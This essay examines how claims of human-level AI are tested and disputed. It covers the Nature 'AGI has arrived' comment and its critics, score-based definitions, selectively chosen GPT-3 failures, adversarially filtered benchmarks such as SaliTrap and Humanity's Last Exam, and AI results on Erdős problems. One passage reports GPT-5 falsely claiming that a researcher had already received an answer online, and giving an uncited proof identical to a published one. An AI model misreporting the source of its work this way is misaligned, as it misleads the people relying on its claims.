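# How claims about AI capabilities are tested, and how test cases are chosen and dated

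## What is being claimed when an AI system is called human-level or general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose competence is about as broad as a person's. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The current dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold conversations, write code and solve mathematical problems. Some researchers think LLMs are already AGI, while others, often citing the same results, think they are nowhere near it.

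Whether a system counts as AGI also matters commercially. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft gets to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an expert panel must now verify the declaration, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

A *capability claim* is a public statement that an AI system, or AI in general, can or cannot do some kind of task. Examples are "AGI has arrived" and "chatbots can't do arithmetic".

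### The vocabulary of testing

A *test case* is one question or task used to check a claim about a system. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The best model scored 8.3% when the exam came out in early 2025 and 48.4% by 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it can no longer separate them. Chatbots already scored above 90% on many popular tests, as the University of Sydney (2026) noted, and this was a major reason for writing a harder exam.

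A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models available at a stated date. The date matters because five models in turn took the top place on the research institute Epoch AI's list of record-holders between December 2025 and June 2026.

*Elicitation* is whatever a tester does to get a system's best performance, including choosing the prompt, the reasoning time, the tools and the number of attempts. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tasks and tools and manages its memory. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in the model's training data.

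Last, a performance is different from an ability. A performance is what a system did on one occasion, with one prompt and one harness. An ability is what it can do across a range of occasions, including ones nobody has tried. Testers observe only performances, and inferring an ability from them can go wrong in either direction. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has, and a contaminated test can let a model perform well without the ability.

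### Four claims that sound alike

The first kind of claim is that a system did X once. For example, language models have produced correct proofs for a few open problems on the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even firm critics of AGI claims, such as Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, do not deny this. Because such a claim reports an event, one case establishes it and later failures do not refute it. To refute a claim about a proof, a critic has to show that the proof has a gap, that someone had already published it, or that a human mathematician supplied the decisive step.

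The claim that *this system does X reliably* is about a rate. Suppose a developer says a model transcribes 99% of sentences correctly. One garbled sentence doesn't refute this, because even if the developer is right and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 sentences is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Refuting the claim would take a fair sample with clearly more than 1% of sentences wrong. Likewise, one successful demonstration doesn't establish reliability, because a system that succeeds only one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts. If nobody has stated the rate, or the kind of task over which it holds, "reliably" is too vague to test.

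*AI cannot do X* is a universal denial, so one genuine success by any system refutes it, while even a thousand failures support it without proving it. An example appears in the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One commenter cites a test by Gary Smith, who has asked current models for a picture of a possum with, say, five body parts labelled. The models draw the possum well but place the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The commenter takes this to show that LLMs have no notion of how things are outside text. Another commenter replies that developers had largely added the vision components afterwards, that this is "probably just an engineering challenge", and that models will probably do very well on the test within one to three years.

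The two are arguing about different claims. "Today's models mislabel possums" describes models at a particular date and may well have been true. "Models of this kind have no grasp of the world outside text" is a theory, and the mislabelled possum is one piece of evidence for it. A single correctly labelled possum would refute "AI cannot label an animal". It would refute the theory only if the person who holds it had committed to predicting that such a picture was impossible.

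No single case can prove or refute the claim that a system is generally as competent as a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad capacities beyond it. What would refute the claim depends almost entirely on what the person making it means by "generally".

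### The case that AGI has arrived

The most discussed claim that AI has reached human level appeared in a *Nature* comment in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at UC San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, this requires both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

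For Chen and colleagues, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or superhuman powers, since individual people have none of these and nobody denies them general intelligence on that account. Nor does it require a mind organised like a human one. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They call the view that it does not exist even in humans coherent, but set it aside as too far from most AI discourse. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general and conclude that AGI is a flawed concept for describing where AI is going. If they are right, evidence that a system is human-level is not evidence that it is general.

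Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 to ask whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. It covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
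- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

They argue that frontier models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026, and that the third is unfair to require because almost no human would meet it. Evidence for the Turing-test tier includes a recent experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Philosophers call the step from this evidence to the conclusion an inference to the best explanation. People judge whether a colleague understands something from her behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside her head. No one test is definitive, but the evidence accumulates until intelligence is the most reasonable explanation. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. The main rival account is the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, on which LLMs only recombine patterns from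 their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of this sort of responding to each success by dropping one supposed limit and naming another. That criticism is fair to anyone who predicted failure on a new problem and then dismissed the model's success, but it doesn't apply to sceptics who never thought test performance was the right kind of evidence, and they wrote most of the published replies.

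### The replies

On Leiter Reports, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years. But most of the replies were critical, most sharply of the comparison between people and machines.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and judge both by their output. Vannacci calls this symmetry "fictitious", arguing that our concept of intelligence comes from human beings and that, since nobody fully understands how a human mind works, there is no competing explanation of what people do. Engineers built LLMs, however, and these systems work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci considers that mechanism sufficient to explain their output without intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that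 the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

Vannacci is right that we know some things about where a model's answers come from, and it would be strange to ignore them. But the standard of proof he draws from this is much harder to accept. A computer's behaviour always has a mechanism that accounts for it, so it is hard to think of any test case, now or in the future, that would meet the standard. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day fully explained the brain. It is also doubtful how much is "known". Leon Bergen, one of the four behind the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing what happens inside it when it solves a geometry problem.

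The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, gives what seems a better version of the objection. Imagine a table so large that it lists a good reply to every possible typed input. It would perform perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent, so performance alone cannot be the criterion. We trust performance in people because we also know that they are people, with ordinary human brains, and that they aren't getting answers from a hidden phone. Maudlin thinks that using this background evidence is good reasoning, not bias. Similarly, a shopper can recognize real fruit at a glance, but not once she learns that the shop also stocks convincing fakes.

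Maudlin's table shows that good output does not *entail* intelligence. Chen and colleagues can grant that, because an inference to the best explanation does not require entailment. The example is still useful to testers because a model whose training data contained the exam answers is a small, practical version of the table, and they can check for such contamination. These checks would not satisfy Maudlin, who said no when asked whether any level of performance could persuade him on its own. His position is respectable, but it does not depend on how the next test comes out.

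Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the argument. The definition measures a system against the tasks that humans can do. But when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call this anthropocentric bias and say that people would readily credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence. Story replies that even if people would, the alien would still not have *general* intelligence by the stated definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as if the two were the same. These complaints are less dramatic than the black-box objection but more damaging, because if a definition changes when it is challenged, no one can use it to decide which failures count.

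Quattrociocchi and colleagues object most strongly to the word "general". They say AGI used to mean robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that people who find it in today's systems have redefined it as high scores across many tests. They cite a 1964 study in which Herrnstein and Loveland reported that pigeons could learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Few would conclude from this that pigeons have flexible powers of abstraction. The paper also cites a comparison of how people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

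That study is useful because it identifies a kind of case, sources with poor evidence, in which two systems with matching scores behave differently. Other parts of the reply are weaker. The finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI reflects the firms as much as the AI. The list of what "current" systems lack, from persistent goals to long-horizon reasoning, describes systems from early 2026 at the latest.

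A commenter on Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people wonder whether "it" is intelligent. "It" could be a model, a particular version of that model, a single conversation, or the model together with its harness. This ambiguity probably doesn't refute the whole thesis, though the commenter thinks it does. But testers do have to specify what they are testing before they can attribute a result to it.

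### A definition that yields a score

One way to avoid this argument is to list the components of general intelligence in advance and score systems on them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this some months before the *Nature* comment. Its co-authors include Marcus, who also co-wrote the reply above. The paper defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of data about which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and assigns 10 points to each, so a system needs 100 points to count as AGI.

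GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, 3 for speed, and 0 for forming new long-term memories. It ran in its "Auto" mode and might have scored differently in another. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, although several newer systems had overtaken GPT-5.

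Put the two definitions next to each other and the same facts change their weight.

| Fact about a system | Chen and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It wins olympiad gold in mathematics | Strong evidence, expert tier | Adds nothing if mathematics already has its 10 points, as with GPT-5 |
| It states falsehoods with confidence | Does not disqualify it; people misremember too | Costs up to 4 points; GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost all 4 |
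| It works slowly | Speed is not part of intelligence | Costs up to 10 points; GPT-5 lost 7 |
| It has no body | Irrelevant | Motor skills carry no marks |

Suppose that a model remembers nothing of yesterday's conversation. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it cannot be AGI, because a score of 100 requires every ability, so one well-established gap is enough to refute the claim. Chen and colleagues' definition requires only "almost all cognitive tasks", which can allow for this gap, so a critic would have to find many more. The harness also matters, because developers can give a model very long inputs or a search tool so that it behaves as if it remembered. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the ability. Someone who judges by results might reasonably ask why a workaround that works shouldn't count.

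A score depends on choices just as an argument does, although it looks more objective. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one option among many, and that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia that the total conceals. Their top score also represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which is much more than having a degree.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much hangs on the adding-up alone. Write s₁ to s₁₀ for a model's ten marks, each as a percentage. The generalised mean is

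M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, in which strengths make up for weaknesses. As p falls, weak areas lower the result more. Fourati calculates several scores for GPT-5 from the same test results. The ordinary average is 58%, one point above the current published total. The geometric mean (p = 0) is 16%, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 0%. Averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives 24%, the figure Fourati prefers. GPT-5's zero for memory would make the geometric mean zero as well if Fourati did not replace zeros with a tiny positive number.

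Other definitions also differ, in this case over whether learning speed matters. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks, so by his definition a high score on a familiar kind of exam is little evidence of intelligence. Chen and colleagues do not count learning speed, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year.

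*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet's definition, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by both depth and breadth. There was too little evidence to judge it under economic definitions, which are based on whether AI can replace human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer systems or for a second judge.

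## How do critics choose the cases they publish?

People who doubt that AI systems are generally competent tend to argue from examples of mistakes. Their readers rarely learn how many other questions the critics tried, or how the system did on those. The best documented case is a set of tests from August 2020 on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user typed, rather than replying as a chatbot would, so most of the test cases are openings of very short stories, and the test was whether the model continued them sensibly.

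### The GPT-3 tests of August 2020

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) includes all 157 of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's runs, which cover about 80 prompts. Marcus also co-wrote the 2026 reply to the *Nature* comment, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. They tried nine of the prompts at one setting and the rest at two. One setting makes the model return its most probable continuation, and the other adds some randomness. They graded the continuations themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which were nearly right or only barely possible.

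In one item, you absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, you are very thirsty, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had designed the items to be hard for the language technology of the day. They had also tested items on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded every item that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of the discarded items. Because they had selected the items this way, and because the list contains near-duplicates, they called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

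They were right to, because leaving out prompts that AI Dungeon handled well could have raised GPT-3's failure rate substantially. Failures made up 45% of the runs. If AI Dungeon had handled half of the original prompts well, and GPT-3 would have handled the same ones well, GPT-3's failure rate on all the prompts Marcus and Davis wrote would have been about 22%. If AI Dungeon had handled nine in ten well, the rate would have been between 4% and 5%. Nobody can now say which figure is closer to the true rate.

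OpenAI is partly responsible for the small sample. It refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3 while giving it to many journalists, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They reasonably complained that this forced them to test fewer examples than they wanted. Limited access doesn't explain why they kept no list of the prompts they dropped, which would have taken very little work.

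They presented the results to the public in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, under a headline saying that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". The article prints six of GPT-3's answers, all failures. It links to the full list but does not mention the 71 successes or the pre-test on AI Dungeon.

For at least two of the six prompts, the list also records a success at the other setting. One prompt describes a dining table that is too wide for a doorway. The printed answer is to saw the door in half and remove the top, while the unprinted one is to take the table apart. Another prompt begins with somebody stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The printed answer turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, while in the unprinted one the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass.

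The setting seems to have mattered a great deal. Among the first 45 runs on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 when it had to give its most probable continuation, and in 2 of 22 when the continuation was chosen partly at random. Someone who wanted to make GPT-3 look good or bad could have done so by changing the setting and keeping the same prompts.

The six failures are enough to show that nobody should have relied on GPT-3 for everyday advice, which is one of the article's conclusions. But Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 had no sense at all of how words relate to the world. Six failures can't establish that it had none, and anyone who claims so also has to explain the 71 successes.

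Readers of the full list objected at the time on two grounds. One was that the cases were selected, and there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes on AI Dungeon for every recorded failure. If the game had behaved exactly like GPT-3, every run on the list would have been a failure. This objection invalidates the totals, which Marcus and Davis had already disowned, but it doesn't undermine any individual failure.

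The other, more damaging objection was to the grading. Several prompts describe something bizarre, and Marcus and Davis marked GPT-3 down for continuing in the same spirit. In one, you have no spoon and try to drink your soup with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 had you ask your neighbour to share his spoon, and they graded this a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, even though the prompt already described something nobody does. Even the grape-juice story reads like the start of a poisoning, and a person asked to finish it might well have had someone die.

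Marcus and Davis anticipated a related reply, that GPT-3 often gets the answer right if someone rewords the question. When they themselves reworded the juice question as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly picked "safe". They answered that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to trust the system, but a weaker reason to think it lacks the relevant knowledge, since a model with no knowledge of grape juice would have had to guess.

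### Four ways to find a failure

Marcus and Davis relied mainly on intuition about where a system would fail. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) is a clearer example of this approach. Davis told a later version of GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when the cow would be alive again. The model answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born. Davis tried several rewordings, some of which got acceptable answers. He describes the collection as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", but says that it still represents most of what he ran and mentions leaving out about ten correct answers to one story. Such a disclosure takes little effort and helps readers judge roughly how much to discount the results. He and Marcus also re-ran their 2020 tests that summer, without cherry-picking.

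Some test cases are older than the system that fails them. The magazine article reuses a question about clothes left at the dry cleaner's from Marcus's critique of GPT-2, the previous model, and takes a story about a birthday present from a 1972 doctoral thesis. Nobody could have written these to target GPT-3's particular weaknesses, but Marcus and Davis would still have left them out if AI Dungeon had passed.

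Critics can also derive cases from a theory of why systems fail. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose that conspicuous details in a question, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate before checking whether the task is possible. They call this salience bias. In their mathematical version, each extra number multiplies the odds that a model notices the problem by e^(−λ), where λ is how strongly that number distracts the model. If λ is 0.2, a model with even odds of noticing the problem when the question contains no numbers would notice it only about 23% of the time when the question contains six.

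A theory like this predicts where a system will succeed as well as where it will fail, so the results can count against it. In Wu and colleagues' data, models did worse on questions with more numbers. This supports the theory only moderately, because the researchers compared different questions instead of adding numbers to the same one. The questions with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons.

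Other critics collect mistakes that are already circulating online. A question such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spreads easily because anyone can see why "walk" is wrong. People have little reason to post correct answers, so a collection of screenshots shows that a mistake happened but contains almost no information about how often it happens. The screenshots also usually omit the system's version and settings.

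*Adversarial filtering* automates the search for failures. The test-builder produces many candidate items, tests them on a chosen model, and keeps only the ones the model fails. Marcus and Davis did a rough version of this by hand with AI Dungeon. Test-builders now do it on a much larger scale, often using language models to write the candidates.

### How a filter builds a test

Wu and colleagues used such a filter in July 2026 to build SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 everyday questions that each ask for help with something impossible. One item asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel, given the distance, his walking pace, the fee per trip and a 60-minute deadline. The sand would run straight out of the bottom. The procedure goes roughly like this:

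1. Experts write a few scenarios of four kinds: a tool that can't do the job, a setting in which it can't work, an action that breaks the order of time or the limits of the body, and an object that the rules don't accept, such as arcade tokens at a supermarket. A language model writes many more on the same pattern, and software removes near-copies.
2. Model-based checkers confirm that the task is still impossible, that nobody could answer the question while ignoring the impossibility, and that it sounds like something a person would ask.
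3. A strong model attempts the question. Four models take turns in this role: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model grades the reply.
4. If the reply is bad and the question sounds natural, the question qualifies. If the model has seen through it, another model rewrites the question to hide the trap better, and the new version goes back to step 2.
5. The builders repeat the attempt five times and keep the question only if the majority verdict agrees with the original one. They then keep at most five versions of each scenario.

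The fourth step matters most because critics treat a model's correct answer as a defect in the question and revise the question until the model answers incorrectly.

Wu and colleagues then tested 12 models on the finished set. A model avoided the trap if it pointed out the impossibility early and declined to make the plan. It failed if it noticed the problem but did the sums anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30%.

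Wu and colleagues state that they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. The 54.8% figure therefore does not mean that the best of these models misses nearly half of all impossible requests. The researchers also call the bias "pervasive", which makes the caveat easy to forget.

The filter also affected the models unequally. Four of the 12 had served as filters, including the two with the highest scores. If Claude Opus 4.7 had been the filter for a quarter of the questions, it would have been bound to do badly on that quarter, so even perfect answers to the rest would have left it at around 75%. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote and judged candidates during construction, which might have helped or hurt its score. The 207 questions that all 12 models failed are better evidence of a shared weakness, because eight of those models had no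 part in the filtering.

### Knowing and not using

Wu and colleagues found that models often had the knowledge they failed to use. They took replies in which four of the models had noticed a trap but gone along with it, and asked the questions again in three ways. Every model correctly refused over 90% of the time when told outright that the question contained an impossible premise, and also when asked only whether the bare statement was possible, without the story. A gentler hint worked as well or nearly as well for three of the models, but corrected only 60% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.6.

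This is less surprising than it sounds, because the models had already noticed the trap. A second experiment covers the cases where models had noticed nothing. Wu and colleagues began every question with an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57.4% of traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. The share of questions on which they did the whole task without objecting fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

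Many of the failures therefore came from how the question was asked, which is a matter of elicitation. GPT-3's defenders made a similar claim about rewording in 2020, with much weaker evidence. But a user who doesn't suspect a trap still won't add the instruction. Every question in SaliTrap has a trap, so a model that had merely become suspicious of everything would score better too, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a model that had learned to spot traps.

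### What the score is relative to

The sharpest criticism of this way of building tests predates SaliTrap by some years. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a talk from around 2022, Bowman argues that a filtered test shows neither how good a model is nor which of two models is better.

If a careful accountant does 10,000 sums and the 40 she gets wrong are made into an arithmetic test, her score on it is 0%. The same method would produce the same score for anyone who makes any mistakes at all, or whose answers to debatable questions differ from the examiner's. Bowman concludes that an absolute score on a test set chosen this way is meaningless, and people who treat it as a measure of ability end up understating what AI systems can do.

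When critics keep only the cases that a filter model fails, that model scores zero by construction, and models that resemble it do badly too. A model from another family may score higher because it makes different mistakes. Bowman calls these patterns ranking artifacts. SaliTrap used four filter models in turn, so none of them scored zero, but this only reduces the problem.

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 expert questions described earlier, went through a similar screen. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors had to try each question on several frontier models before submitting it. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it might have guessed. Contributors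 made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Expert reviewers and organisers then cut these down.

The scores in the published paper look like this.

| Model | Used to screen the questions? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
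| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". The screening models still scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts and guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right. The paper therefore warns against reading small movements near zero as progress. Screening can't fully explain the low scores, since DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were not used in it and still scored within a point of o1, which was. The questions are also hard, and models of one generation tend to fail the same ones. The exam is probably a fair measure of how far later models have moved beyond those of 2024, but the near-zero starting point is not a fair measure of the 2024 models' ability, because the screening lowered their scores.

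Filtering also collects bad questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, and the question survives. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that the models "failed" all of them. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or about 16%. Expert reviewers were meant to catch such questions, but they did not have to verify every solution in full. In their final audit, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. Not every disagreement is an error, and the makers point out that some answers rest on unpublished research or on decades-old papers. Still, nobody should expect a perfect model to score 100%. The debatable gradings in the GPT-3 list may have the same origin, since a search for failures also turns up prompts where what counts as a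 sensible answer is open to dispute.

### Choosing before looking

The alternative is to choose the items without consulting a model. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026), Yang and Wang did this for one set of problems and used a filter for another, which makes the difference unusually easy to see. For the first set, they ranked 1,280 mechanics items by features of the problems themselves, such as how badly the usual textbook shortcuts go wrong and how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the data. They kept roughly the hardest tenth and fixed the set before any model saw it.

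Of the 13 models that took this set, 11 solved at least 45 of the 52 problems, and four solved all of them. A filtered test could not have shown this, because the filter would have removed such easy problems. But a set can't distinguish between models when most of them solve nearly all of it.

So Yang and Wang built a harder set, this time using a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to help choose the types of problem. They generally kept a type only if Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial versions, and they dropped one type because Sonnet 5 succeeded at it. They then generated fresh problems of the remaining types for the test. Scores ranged from 0 to 25 out of 25. Sonnet 5 solved 13 problems, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, solved the same 13 and 11 more. Yang and Wang warn that this comparison favours the newer model because they chose problem types that the older one tended to fail. They add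 that changing the numbers in the problems does not remove this bias.

Yang and Wang also paired 30 sound problems with 30 impossible versions. In one impossible version, a gauge reading contradicts the way the beam must bend, and in another, the load exceeds what the beam can carry. The sound problems serve as a control, which SaliTrap lacks. When Yang and Wang changed the answer format so that models could mark a problem "flawed", Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 9 of the impossible problems to rejecting all 30, but the number of sound problems it solved fell from 24 to 19.

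Both studies tested GPT-5.5, which avoided 45.5% of the traps in SaliTrap and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible engineering problems. The tasks are very different, and the engineering prompt offered the status "cannot solve", which made objecting easier. But GPT-5.5 was also one of the models used to filter SaliTrap's cases, whereas its mistakes had no influence on the engineering problems. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5.5 accepts impossible premises in general. Three other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 engineering problems, but Wu and colleagues tested none of the three, so the SaliTrap scores may not describe them.

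Even with a fixed set of problems, someone still decides which run to report. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth run with the same prompts. Yang and Wang published all four numbers, and can't tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's results vary that much between runs. A critic who had tried only the fourth run, or a supporter who had tried only the third, would have had a misleading result to report in good faith.

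### Why hunt for failures at all?

It is still legitimate to look for failures. If somebody claims that a system *always* handles a kind of question, one genuine failure refutes the claim, however long the critic searched for it. But in 2020 hardly anyone responsible had made such a claim about GPT-3. Marcus and Davis themselves described OpenAI's technical paper as fairly reserved on whether the model was a step towards general intelligence.

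Hunting for failures is also the practical way to find rare ones. Suppose a system goes badly wrong once in every thousand uses. A random sample of 100 cases will miss the problem about 90% of the time, yet a million uses will produce around a thousand failures. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does. A silly story about grape juice does none. In one of Yang and Wang's examples, an analysis describes a part as tightly fitted after a spin test has already loosened it. An engineer who accepts the calculation will base later work on a tight fit that no longer exists. For a user in that position, a filtered collection of failures is more useful than an average score, because it shows what to check.

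Searching for failures can't establish a rate such as one in a thousand. That requires a sample that nobody has selected for failure. Bowman thinks filtering is fine for studying how a model behaves and for gathering training material. For the test itself, he recommends what he calls the slow, boring way, using the failures already found to decide what is worth measuring, hiring careful people to write a representative set of examples, and checking every one, even if the resulting test is small.

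## How do developers and supporters choose theirs?

Companies that build AI systems are tempted to leave out the questions a model got wrong, while critics can leave out the ones it answered well. A company can also report only the best of many runs, test several versions and publish only the highest score, or quote only the benchmarks that suit it, all without saying anything false.

Much of the best evidence about this comes from mathematics, where mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. It is harder to decide what we can learn from it about the system that wrote it.

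### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, along with partial results on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Weil deleted the post.

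According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had first written, correctly, that GPT-5 identified ten problems "listed as open", and had mentioned that this took thousands of queries. When Weil repeated the claim, he replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved" and didn't mention the queries.

GPT-5's work was still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI, describes some of the searches. For one problem, GPT-5 found a 1984 paper that proves a more general result and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Another solution was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German article, which GPT-5 translated and explained. An ordinary keyword search would probably have missed both. The searches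 were good evidence that GPT-5 could find overlooked solutions in the literature, but Weil had announced a different capability.

The same collection includes a case that was harder to catch. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave them several faulty arguments, and at one point it falsely claimed that one of them had already asked the question online and received an answer. Eventually it produced an elegant, correct proof of half the result, and they proved the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. GPT-5 had given no citation, and if they hadn't come across Alon's paper, they might well have published the proof in good faith as an AI discovery.

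### Solutions that held up

Later claims did not all fail in the same way. Liu (2026) reviews the main ones in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems in January 2026, but not all of the problems were still open. Problem 397 had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

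The unit-distance problem was an important one. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), which grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this using algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Alon called it a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post. Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, now calls this and two other AI solutions a "watershed moment".

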